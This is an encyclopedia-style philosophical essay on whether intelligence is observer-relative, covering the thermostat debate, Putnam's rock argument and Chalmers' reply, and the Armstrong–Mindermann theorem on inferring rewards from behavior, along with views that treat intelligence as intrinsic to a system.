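# Observer-Relative Intelligence and the "Anything Goes" Objection

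## What it means to call intelligence observer-relative

Observer-relative accounts of intelligence hold that whether a system is intelligent, or how intelligent it is, depends partly on who is observing it and with what tools. Philosophers, computer scientists and biologists have defended versions of this view since the middle of the twentieth century. The rival view is that a system's intelligence, like its mass, does not depend on who is studying it. Critics of observer-relative accounts object that if the observer matters, any object can count as intelligent for somebody, and the word no longer excludes anything.

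Much of the argument concerns the household thermostat, which turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. One person calls this a switch that responds to temperature, while another says it is trying to keep the room comfortable. The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) defended the second description in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He ascribed to the thermostat three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed nothing else to it, not even an opinion about whether the heat is on. The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, called the same device a hunk of metal and said it was not a candidate for belief.

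Everyday behavior will rarely show that either person is wrong, because both expect the same things. For example, McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, imagines telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a switch also expects the furnace to go off.

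Particular claims about a device's beliefs or goals can still be false. McCarthy describes a time when the upstairs of his house was too hot. One hypothesis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold up there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. A plumber refuted both by tracing the fault to a stuck valve. Similarly, somebody who says the thermostat wants a warm room, and means that it would find another source of heat if the furnace died, is mistaken about thermostats. The plumber cannot settle the more general question of whether the device has beliefs and goals or only behaves as if it did.

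An *attribution* is a claim that a system has intelligence, a goal, a belief, a memory or another mental capacity. An *observer* is whoever or whatever makes the attribution, with its own knowledge, instruments and purposes. Observers need not be people. McCarthy pointed out that a trip-planning program would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers. An attribution is *observer-relative* if it is true or false only once someone has specified an observer or an observer's choices. A feature is *intrinsic* if it belongs to the system regardless of who observes it.

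Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, illustrates the contrast with hearts and chairs. Hearts pump blood whether or not anyone describes them as pumps. But if an explorer found a rock of exactly the right shape for a chair, it would not function as one until someone used it or regarded it that way. Searle holds that computation is observer-relative in the same way, and he had already insisted in 1980 that the line between minds and everything else must be intrinsic. Claims about chairs can still be false. A guest who takes a household's coffee table for a chair is mistaken, given how the household uses it.

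### Three ways of depending on an observer

People who call intelligence observer-relative do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some mean that an attribution depends on a chosen description. Before asking whether the thermostat pursues a goal, someone has to decide where the system ends (the box on the wall, or the box plus the furnace?), what counts as its own action and what counts as a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, call a set of choices like this a reference frame, or *frame* for short. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, without one. Take a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. On a permissive standard it has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and on a stricter standard it has no goal worth the name. The observer's psychology plays almost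 no part in this, since anyone who adopts the same frame should reach the same verdict. (Abel and colleagues write about agency and leave open how it relates to intelligence.)

Others mean that an attribution depends on what the observer knows and can do. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, they assume that the computer will work as designed and predict from what its parts are for. In the *intentional stance*, they treat it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever makes most sense given them. An opponent takes the intentional stance toward the computer,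 an engineer redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. For Dennett, then, whether the computer counts as an intentional system depends on which strategy a person is using to make sense of its behavior.

The opponent's choice reflects a limitation, since by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design. McCarthy similarly argues that even with a program's complete code, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly to be useful, so ascribing beliefs may be the only practical way to predict anything. An observer with greater powers would not have this problem. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay on Dennett's later work, retells his example of Martians who can predict human society particle by particle. To them, people would be as simple as thermostats are to people.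 *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, by the biologist Levin (2022), likewise calls estimates of intelligence observer-dependent. With this kind of relativity, a verdict can change because the observer has learned something, even though the system and the definitions have stayed the same.

On a third reading, to be intelligent is to strike certain judges as intelligent, much as to be funny is to make certain people laugh. Alan Turing suggested something close to this in 1948, when he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our state of mind and training. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* describes intelligence as a human label for a jumble of traits that helped our ancestors, and as existing only relative to human expectations. People readily call border collies intelligent, deny that shrimp and slime molds are, and disagree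 about birds.

To see how these differ, suppose a child says the thermostat is clever and a heating engineer says it isn't. They may have different systems in mind, because the child is counting the furnace. Or the engineer may know the mechanism so well that she has no use for talk of its beliefs. Or they may agree on all of that, and the child is just easier to impress. Agreeing on which system they mean would end the first disagreement, and teaching the child how the thermostat works might end the second, but doing both might not end the third.

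### Why relative need not mean arbitrary

Speed is relative too, but a train can't have whatever speed one likes. A seated passenger measures the carriage's speed as zero, while someone on the platform measures it as 60 miles per hour. Fowler, in *Adding Velocities*, adds a person who walks toward the front at 3 miles per hour relative to the train, and so moves at 63 relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct. But if the seated passenger times the walker with a slow stopwatch and gets 4, that measurement is wrong even in the passenger's own frame.

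The person on the platform can even show that the passenger is wrong, because a rule connects the two figures. Einstein, in *Relativity*, writes the speed of the train as v, the walker's speed along the carriage as w and the walker's speed relative to the embankment as W. In classical mechanics:

W = v + w

Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. The rule later needed correcting because, as Fowler explains, a flash of light has the same speed relative to the train and relative to the ground, which simple addition does not allow. The corrected rule is W = (v + w) / (1 + vw/c²), where c is the speed of light. For people on trains, the difference is far too small to notice. So observers can be wrong both about speeds within a frame and about how to get from one frame to another.

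Attributions of intelligence have no rule like this yet. One seems most feasible for relativity to a frame, because if one person counts only the box on the wall and another includes the furnace, each can usually work out what the other would say. However, the two frames in the train example differ by a single number, v, while the frames that Abel and colleagues describe can differ in the boundary, the variables used to decide what caused what, the standard for having a goal and the standard for adapting. Abel and colleagues do not yet define a frame formally, and without that definition no one can write a formula to convert between frames.

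When observers differ in knowledge, conversion seems to work mostly in one direction. A plumber who knows about the stuck valve can explain why the householder suspected a false belief, but the householder cannot work out what the plumber is about to find. Observers can still be right or wrong. On jbkjr's reading of Dennett, no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but how well the intentional stance models that system from a given observer's position is an objective fact. A conversion rule for judges' responses would have to be a psychological finding about how one group's reactions predict another's, and it is hard to see why it would be as simple as addition.

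McCarthy relies on a shared theory, which is weaker than a conversion rule. Two ski instructors might disagree about why a student fell, one blaming his unbent knees and the other his failure to put weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. The film can't show what would have happened if the student had bent his knees, but the instructors share a theory of skiing, and within that theory the question can have a definite answer. McCarthy thinks ascriptions of belief can work this way. Under his theory, the beliefs ascribed to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly over time, help explain what the machine does in terms of its goals, and be as few as possible. The last condition rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone.

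McCarthy doubts that, for systems of practical interest, two very different sets of beliefs could pass the same test. He compares the problem to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. A thermostat resembles a very short message. McCarthy himself considers replacing its original three beliefs with two, one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is not clear which version is better. His argument is stronger for systems that do more. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He doubts that a purely physiological account would reveal what these behaviors have in common. An account that never mentioned food would miss a real pattern,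 while very little is lost by calling the thermostat a switch.

A theory helps settle a dispute only if both sides accept it. The film settles the matter for two people because they already share a theory of skiing. Searle does not accept McCarthy's theory of belief, so a thermostat that passes McCarthy's test gives him no reason to change his mind.

### The objection as an argument

Searle put the "anything goes" objection in terms of minds. If the line between the mental and the nonmental depended only on the observer, he wrote, "it would be up to any beholder to treat people as nonmental" and hurricanes as mental. A science of the mind is supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. Searle argued that if thermostats have beliefs, then minds are everywhere and there is no such difference to explain.

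The worry predates the exchange between Searle and McCarthy. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, 1943) defined purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and immediately conceded that readers might find those words too vague to be useful. McCarthy answered Searle by denying that he had ever meant to include telephones and light switches. He said that belief is usefully ascribed only to systems about which someone's knowledge can best be expressed that way. A critic can still renew the objection by asking who this "someone" is.

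Here is the argument written out:

1. An attribution of intelligence is true only relative to an observer.
2. For any system and any attribution, some possible observer makes it.
3. No observer is better placed than another.
4. So attributions of intelligence exclude nothing.

If the conclusion is right, every attribution of intelligence is a *trivial attribution*, meaning one that somebody could make of any system, whatever it did. Such an attribution gives no information about the particular system it describes.

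The same argument can be made about speed. A speed is true only relative to a frame, the walker on the train has any given speed below that of light in some possible frame, and none of these frames is privileged. Yet claims about speed still exclude a great deal. Relative to the carriage, the walker is doing 3 miles per hour and not 4. The claim "the walker is doing 63" excludes nothing only if no frame is even implied. So the three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. Premise 2 also has to mean that the possible observer makes the attribution *correctly*, and this can hold for every attribution only if nothing can show an observer to be wrong from that observer's own position. Critics think this is true of intelligence, because the passenger can check the stopwatch against a better one, but a person who finds hurricanes clever seems to have nothing to check that judgement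 against.

Defenders of the main views reject different steps of the argument. People who hold that intelligence belongs to the system itself deny premise 1. Those who treat intelligence as a human judgement deny premise 3, because they give human judges a standing that merely possible observers lack. Dennett and Levin also deny premise 3, Dennett because some observers predict better than others, and Levin because some ways of working with a system achieve more prediction and control for less effort. Abel and colleagues can accept all three premises and reject the step to 4, because a claim made relative to a stated frame can still be false. Their reply is weaker against someone who picks a silly frame, since they call the choice of frame arbitrary. As for premise 2, hardly anyone doubts that a possible observer could *say* that a hurricane is clever. Whether the observer could say it correctly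 depends on how freely a physical object can be described, and Searle thought that any object could be described as a digital computer.

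## The objection that any object can be given any computation or goal

In his 1990 address, Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in a brain. He used the example again in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*.

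If he is right, critics have most of the support they need for premise 2, the claim that for any system and any attribution, some possible observer makes it correctly. Many people who study the mind think that intelligence consists in running the right sort of program. On that view, if a wall runs every such program, an observer who calls the wall intelligent is correct. Critics can argue similarly that an observer can describe any object as pursuing any goal, provided the observer may also decide how good the object is at pursuing it.

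### The wall and the rock

Searle arrived at the wall example by asking what makes something a computer. A carburetor can be made of brass or steel, but only of materials that let it produce a certain physical effect. Computers have no such effect in common, so one builder may use two voltages as the symbols 0 and 1, and another could in principle use cats, mice and cheese. As Searle reads the textbook definition, an object is a computer if somebody can assign 0s and 1s to its states and the states follow one another in the right order. Since people can assign symbols to anything, he concluded that on this definition the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are all digital computers.

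He did not work out how the assignment would go, but Hilary Putnam had done so two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system (one that outside influences can reach), such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

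A rock may look the same for six minutes, but Putnam argues that its exact physical state never repeats, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can label its condition in each successive minute s1 through s6. Now consider a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. If we count the rock as being in A whenever it is in s1, s3 or s5, and in B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6, then it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the machine would. By Putnam's standard, the rock has run the machine.

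The same six minutes will do for other machines. Here is the rock as the controller of a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red:

| Minute | Rock's physical state | Read as the alternating machine | Read as the traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | red |
| 2 | s2 | B | green |
| 3 | s3 | A | amber |
| 4 | s4 | B | red |
| 5 | s5 | A | green |
| 6 | s6 | B | amber |

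A longer program needs more minutes, or a finer division of them, and nothing else. Neither observer has misdescribed the rock's physical states.

The grouping looks like cheating, since s1, s3 and s5 may have nothing in common except that someone put them together. Chalmers doesn't press this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule this one out.

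### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam looks only at the steps the rock happened to take. The rule "from A, go to B" means that B follows whenever the machine is in A, however it got there. If a passer-by's shadow had fallen on the rock at the start of the fourth minute, the rock would have entered a slightly cooler state than s4. That state is not in the table, so the rock would have been in A and then failed to go to B.

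A similar problem arises for states that the machine never reached. The traffic light might have a fault routine in which flashing amber leads to all-red. No fault occurred in those six minutes, so the table has no rock state for flashing amber, and nothing about the rock makes it true that flashing amber would have led to all-red. Putnam's construction matches a *trace* of the machine, the list of states it went through on one occasion, and many different machines could produce the same trace.

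Chalmers then shows that this objection is easy to get around. If we strap a reliable watch to the rock and define the groups by the position of its hands, the shadow no longer matters, because the hands move on regardless. Chalmers calls any part like this a clock. Scratches on the rock can serve as a dial, his term for a part with many possible settings that stays wherever someone leaves it. While the rock has one scratch, the table works as before. To cover the fault routine, we let "first minute, two scratches" stand for flashing amber and "second minute, two scratches" stand for all-red. Then, if the rock had had two scratches, it would have gone from flashing amber to all-red. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton of this sort, and he thinks most physical systems probably contain both.

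For machines that receive no input, Putnam was almost right. Chalmers replies that these machines are too simple to matter to anyone interested in minds. Each state has only one successor, so the machine can only follow a fixed sequence, like a videotape. Thinking requires the ability to respond differently to different events. Even a thermostat has some of this ability, since what it does depends on the room's temperature. If the rock's labels follow the watch, they change on the same schedule whether the room is cold or warm, and the rock can't start a furnace. Putnam himself accepted that an observer can't relabel inputs and outputs as freely as internal states.

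He argued, though, that once an object has the right outward behavior, an observer can find in it any program that would produce that behavior. Chalmers grants a good deal of this too. He imagines two machines that both answer 0 whatever number they receive. One just answers 0, while the other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a recorder that keeps a list of every input so far, an observer can match each possible list to a state of the prime-tester, and the match will hold for every input the machine might have received. The first machine would then count as testing for primes, though most people would say it does not. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but writes that "it seems that we are stuck with it" as long as the machine's states have no internal structure.

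How much this objection matters depends on what one takes intelligence to be. It is not a problem for someone who judges a chess player purely by its moves, because an object still has to make the moves, and a wall makes none. It is a bigger problem for someone who denies that a giant table of stored replies is intelligent, however good the replies are. That person needs facts about what happens inside the object, and if the objection is right, very different accounts of what happens inside are all true.

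Chalmers therefore adds structure by using what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of values. Each value has to correspond to a separate region of the object, and each region has to change as the rule requires, given the values of the others. This must also hold for combinations of values that never occur. An observer could still meet these conditions with a contrived mapping if every region stored the complete history of all the regions. With three regions, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Such a system would soon outgrow the known universe, so no real rock or wall could meet the conditions this way. Chalmers still thinks that the logical possibility of such a system shows a gap in his definition. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each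 transition, but says it isn't obvious how to define this precisely.

Some philosophers doubt that unused possibilities can make such a difference. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers from a weaker result than Putnam's, namely that every open system goes through the trace of a given automaton over a limited period. Chalmers mentions a related argument by Tim Maudlin. Disconnecting an idle part of a machine changes some of what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it doesn't change what the machine actually does, so it is hard to believe that it changes any conscious experience the machine has.

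That worry is serious for consciousness but less so for intelligence, because most people take intelligence to include what a system could do in situations it hasn't met. An examiner who learns that a student memorized the answers to the exam will think less of the student's ability, even though every answer is correct.

### Who does the computing

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a different reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), which considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To play against the waterfall, somebody would need a procedure that turns a chess position into a state of the water and a later state of the water into a move. Aaronson argues that if the procedure would play just as well without the waterfall, the procedure is the chess player. He would take the claim about the waterfall seriously only if the procedure were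 too weak to play chess by itself.

The rock's table fails this test. Whoever filled in the last column had to work out that amber follows green and then write "amber" next to s3. The rock's six states served only as labels, and the numbers 1 to 6 would have worked just as well. A pocket calculator passes the test, because a person who cannot divide two eight-digit numbers in their head can easily read the answer off the display.

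Unlike Chalmers's test, Aaronson's can be applied without knowing how the object works inside, because it measures how much work the observer's translation does. But it is not very informative about very small machines. Hardly any translation is simpler than alternating between A and B, so the test can't show that an alternator saves its observer any effort, even if it was built to alternate, and it can show little more about a thermostat.

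Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result that everything runs every program, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. But he thought a deeper problem would remain. Even if scientists discovered a pattern in his brain with the same structure as a text editor, it would become a computation only when some agent interpreted it as one. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks it is an objective question whether an object's causal organization matches a given automaton. He accepts that most objects match several automata and that an observer chooses which to talk about. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation even allow one system to run several complex automata at once.

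If Searle is right about the deeper problem, every computation depends on an observer, which is premise 1 applied to computation. It doesn't follow that an observer could correctly find WordStar in the wall. By accepting a tighter definition of computation, Searle keeps premise 1 but gives up the part of premise 2 that implied the wall could be said to run WordStar.

### Torpedoes, stones and marbles

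The argument about goals began during the Second World War, when Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* to this work. The paper defines purpose in a way that can apply to both a torpedo and a cat, without examining the inside of either. It defines behavior as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

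Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that only some machines have a purpose in this sense. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its motion is not directed toward any final condition. Engineers design roulette wheels to be purposeless, and somebody can fire a gun at random.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that the 1943 paper's definitions were far too broad. If behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a boulder does in a stream. Taylor also pointed out that the paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, every stone that rolls down a hill ends up correlated with the ground. He also doubted that anyone could identify the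 goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

The 1943 paper adds two conditions that might exclude the stone. Purposeful behavior has to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. It also seems to need *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal correct the object's errors along the way. For example, a torpedo that strays uses signals from the ship to turn back toward it. A candle supplies its own energy as it burns down, but it receives no signals from the candlestick where it will go out.

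In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener relaxed their first condition for purposeful behavior and allowed that passive objects such as a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel could behave purposefully. It is then hard to exclude a marble in a bowl. When pushed away from the bottom, the marble rolls back, which looks a lot like correcting an error.

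Feedback rules out some goals for the marble. If an observer suggests that its goal is to reach the rim, a small push will show that it makes no effort to get there. The observer can still say that the marble wants to reach the rim but is hopeless at it. The marble's movements don't contradict this, because the observer has changed both the marble's supposed goal and how well it supposedly pursues that goal.

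### A reward for every behavior

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what people want from how those people act. A *policy* specifies which action an agent takes in each situation, and a *reward function* scores each action in each situation. The aim is to infer the reward function from the policy, so that a machine could, for example, help a person without a list of that person's preferences.

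Ng and Russell (2000) noted that a reward function that gives every action in every situation a score of zero fits any behavior. No action scores higher than any other, so whatever the agent does is the best it could have done. A doctor, a thermostat and a stone all maximize this reward, so it is trivial to say that a system maximizes it.

Researchers can exclude the zero reward by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, as Ng and Russell did. Under the zero reward, that margin is zero. But this method assumes that the agent chooses well. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs in systematic ways, so an observer who makes this assumption will infer that they wanted to make their mistakes.

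Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair fits the policy π if:

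p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find the planner p and reward function R that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every policy. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns π. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore doesn't apply here. He could object that the rock would not have followed the computation in other circumstances, but even the odd pairs of planner and reward match the policy in every circumstance.

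The broken thermostat from earlier is stuck at 20 degrees wherever the dial is set. Suppose the dial is at 23 and, for simplicity, that we consider only two things the thermostat might do.

| Reading | Score for setting 20 | Score for setting 23 | How it chooses | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no preferences | 0 | 0 | always sets 20, whatever the scores | 20 |
| It loves 20 and is perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | picks the highest score | 20 |
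| It hates 20 and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest score | 20 |
| It wants to obey the dial and is broken | 0 | 1 | always sets 20, whatever the scores | 20 |

These readings agree about what the thermostat will do at 23 and at every other setting. An observer can construct a version of the first three for any policy at all. For the rational reading, give a score of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest score. For the anti-rational reading, put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so:

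(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

An agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like an agent that has the opposite goal and gets every decision wrong. If being intelligent means being good at achieving one's goals, the stuck thermostat can be rated as perfectly intelligent or as unintelligent as possible, depending on which goal we assign it.

Some combinations of goal and planner are still false. If the thermostat wanted to obey the dial and always picked the highest score, it would set the room to 23, and it doesn't. Every reward function fits, but only with a suitable planner. So an observer who decides in advance how rational the thermostat is can be wrong about what it wants. The attribution becomes trivial when the observer may keep adjusting the planner to make the goal fit.

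How to help the thermostat also depends on which reading we choose. A helper should leave it alone if it loves 20, move it off 20 if it hates 20, and repair the dial connection if it is trying to obey. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to the case where an agent's reward function is completely unknown. The helper's regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the result the helper gets. The theorem implies that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

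### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By this measure, the hypothesis that the thermostat hates 20 degrees is only about two minus signs longer than the rational reading, so simplicity does little to rule it out, even though it sounds strained.

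Any pair that fits a policy contains enough information to produce that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The readings on which the agent has no preferences, is perfectly rational or is perfectly anti-rational add very little to the policy, since "pick the highest score" takes only a short loop to write. These readings are therefore among the simplest pairs available. Whatever the right pair is, its negative is about as simple, so an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

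Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair for human beings is much more complicated than these, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people wanted would have to separate how much of each offer for chocolate came from liking it and how much came from the digits. The claim that the right pair is more complicated is a conjecture. The rest of the argument holds for programming languages that can express operations such as negation briefly, but not for every language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair has the shortest program.

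Almost everyone would interpret the thermostat as having a broken dial, because they know what dials are for and that nobody makes thermostats to avoid a particular temperature. They can't learn this from the thermostat's behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they are going wrong.

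Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior. They conclude that an account of a person's preferences and mistakes also contains information about the culture and personality of whoever gives it. This is a fairly precise version of the idea that an attribution depends on the observer.

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behavior. An observer who opens the thermostat might find a snapped wire between the dial and the switch. This is good evidence that the thermostat was built to follow the dial and is broken, since a device built to avoid 20 degrees would hardly need the wire. This inference still relies on a belief about why people put wires in devices, but the observer can support that belief with other evidence about thermostats.

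### Two readings that instruments can check

Sometimes an instrument can confirm two descriptions of the same object. Bongard and Levin (2022), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, call this *polycomputing*, where a single material carries out several computations at once and all the results appear at the same spot. One of their examples is a material made of stiff and soft particles. Vibrations enter at two input particles and travel through the rest to an output particle. How much the output particle moves depends on how the stiff and soft particles are arranged.

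Bongard and other researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find an arrangement of particles that works as an AND gate at one vibration frequency and as an XOR gate at a higher one. The algorithm tries out many arrangements, deletes the ones that do badly and makes randomly altered copies of the ones that do better. An AND gate responds only when both of its inputs are on, and an XOR gate responds only when exactly one is. If both inputs vibrate at both frequencies, the output particle should therefore vibrate at the lower frequency but not at the higher. If only one input vibrates, it should do the reverse. Bongard and Levin report that materials with only 30 parts can compute two logical functions in this way, without any quantum effects.

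Two observers who each listen to a different frequency will give different answers about which gate this is, and both will be right. A third observer might call it an OR gate at the lower frequency, meaning that it responds there when either input is on. That observer is wrong, and can find out by vibrating one input alone. All three choose a frequency and a threshold for what counts as vibrating, but the material's response to each combination of inputs determines whether their description is correct. In the case of the rock, somebody assigned the traffic light's colors to whatever states occurred, so no measurement of those states could have shown that the colors were wrong.

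The observer may not matter much here. Someone with a better instrument could pick up both frequencies and report both gates, just as a technician can report that one computer is running two programs. Both descriptions are true for every observer, so the two gates alone don't establish Bongard and Levin's stronger conclusion that researchers should stop asking what a system is *really* computing.

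Bongard and Levin think a computation has to be useful, so they add a requirement that something counts as polycomputing only if other devices or other parts of the material can read the results. This helps with the rock, because nothing in or around it responds to s1, s3 and s5 as if they were the same signal. Those states are grouped together only in the table.

These arguments support premise 2, though more strongly for goals than for computation. Any goal fits any behavior if the observer may also choose the planner, while Putnam's result covers only automata without inputs, or the internal workings of objects that already behave correctly. The arguments don't prove premise 3, that no observer is better placed than another. Showing that somebody *can* read the rock as a traffic light doesn't show that this reading is as good as a geologist's, and the geologist can say what would happen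 if the rock got hot. The stuck thermostat is a harder case for anyone who wants to rank observers, because an observer can predict its behavior equally well from any of the four readings.

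## The view that intelligence is a property of the system itself

Some philosophers and biologists hold that real goals or thoughts require something particular inside a system, which the system has or lacks regardless of who is looking. On this view, someone who opens the stuck thermostat and finds a snapped wire learns only what its makers wanted it to do, because a thermostat has no wants of its own. Three of the four readings of the thermostat are then false, however well they predict its behavior.

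People who take this view deny premise 1, that an attribution of intelligence is true only relative to an observer. In Searle's terms, they think intelligence is intrinsic. A critic will ask which intrinsic property intelligence is, and whether anyone can check for it without assuming the answer.

### Making and maintaining oneself

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023) lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence, including reasoning, learning and setting one's own goals. He thinks that only living things set their own goals, and that they can do so because they make themselves.

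His main example is a cell. Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins work only when folded into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. To keep those conditions steady, the cell needs a membrane with transporters that let nutrients in and waste out. The membrane and transporters are made of fats and proteins that the metabolism produced. Each part that steers the process depends on other such parts and helps to produce others. Biologists call this arrangement *organizational closure* and the resulting self-making *autopoiesis*.

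Like organisms, hurricanes and candle flames take in energy and keep their shape for a while. But Jaeger argues that organisms also use the energy to build the structures that keep the process going. By this standard a hurricane has no goals, even if somebody finds it clever. A bacterium has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. When it swims toward food it acts on its own behalf, though Jaeger doesn't think this takes any thought or intention. A language model has the task of completing text only because people built it to. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, so no feat by a program would change his mind.

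It is less clear that the source of a goal matters. Border collies herd sheep because breeders kept the dogs that were good at it. People imposed this goal from outside, yet it would be strange to deny that the dog wants to herd. Jaeger could reply that a collie also keeps itself alive, whatever its breeders did. But then his argument depends on self-maintenance, and a machine that maintained itself should qualify even if engineers had designed it to.

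Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production, but he doubts that an imitation would be alive. Computers keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the two are mixed. Genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. A program that simulates a cell does not make the chips it runs on. A critic can accept that this difference is real and still ask why it should matter for intelligence and not just for being alive.

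In 2024 Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a blog post called *Why TAME is lame* (TAME stands for "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere"). The philosopher Matthew Segall replied in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024). By Segall's account, Jaeger's main complaint was that Levin exaggerates the importance of electrical fields in development and evolution. A reader's summary in an online forum thread, *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, adds a charge closer to the "anything goes" objection. According to this summary, Levin talks of cells having minds but relies on ordinary mechanisms when he has to explain anything. "Intelligence" would then be a new name for familiar control loops, such as the one in a thermostat.

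Levin told Segall that "machine" and "organism" are labels for ways of dealing with a system, and that one system can call for both. For example, orthopedic surgeons treat the body as a simple machine for some purposes and then rely on it to heal itself. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) add that cells adapt to new circumstances through the same molecular events that biologists usually describe in mechanical terms. These replies challenge Jaeger's sharp distinction between organisms and machines, but they don't answer the charge of renaming. To answer it, Levin has to show that describing a system as intelligent achieves something that describing its control loops does not.

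### Having states that mean something

The philosopher Fred Adams sets a much stricter standard than Jaeger. In *Cognition Wars* (2018), he denies that plants and bacteria have cognition, a broad term covering thinking, learning and remembering. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, he holds that a cognitive state must be about something, present that thing under a particular aspect, and be capable of being wrong.

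Adams explains the condition about aspects with the example of a warming room, which Sims retells in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Anyone who senses the rising temperature also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because these are the same thing. But a person can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules.

Adams compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when a sensor detects something in the way. Both respond to information without thinking. In passages quoted by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo in *Are plants cognitive?*, he says that taking Dennett's intentional stance toward a plant is harmless as a heuristic but not if meant literally, so for him an attribution can be useful even when it is false.

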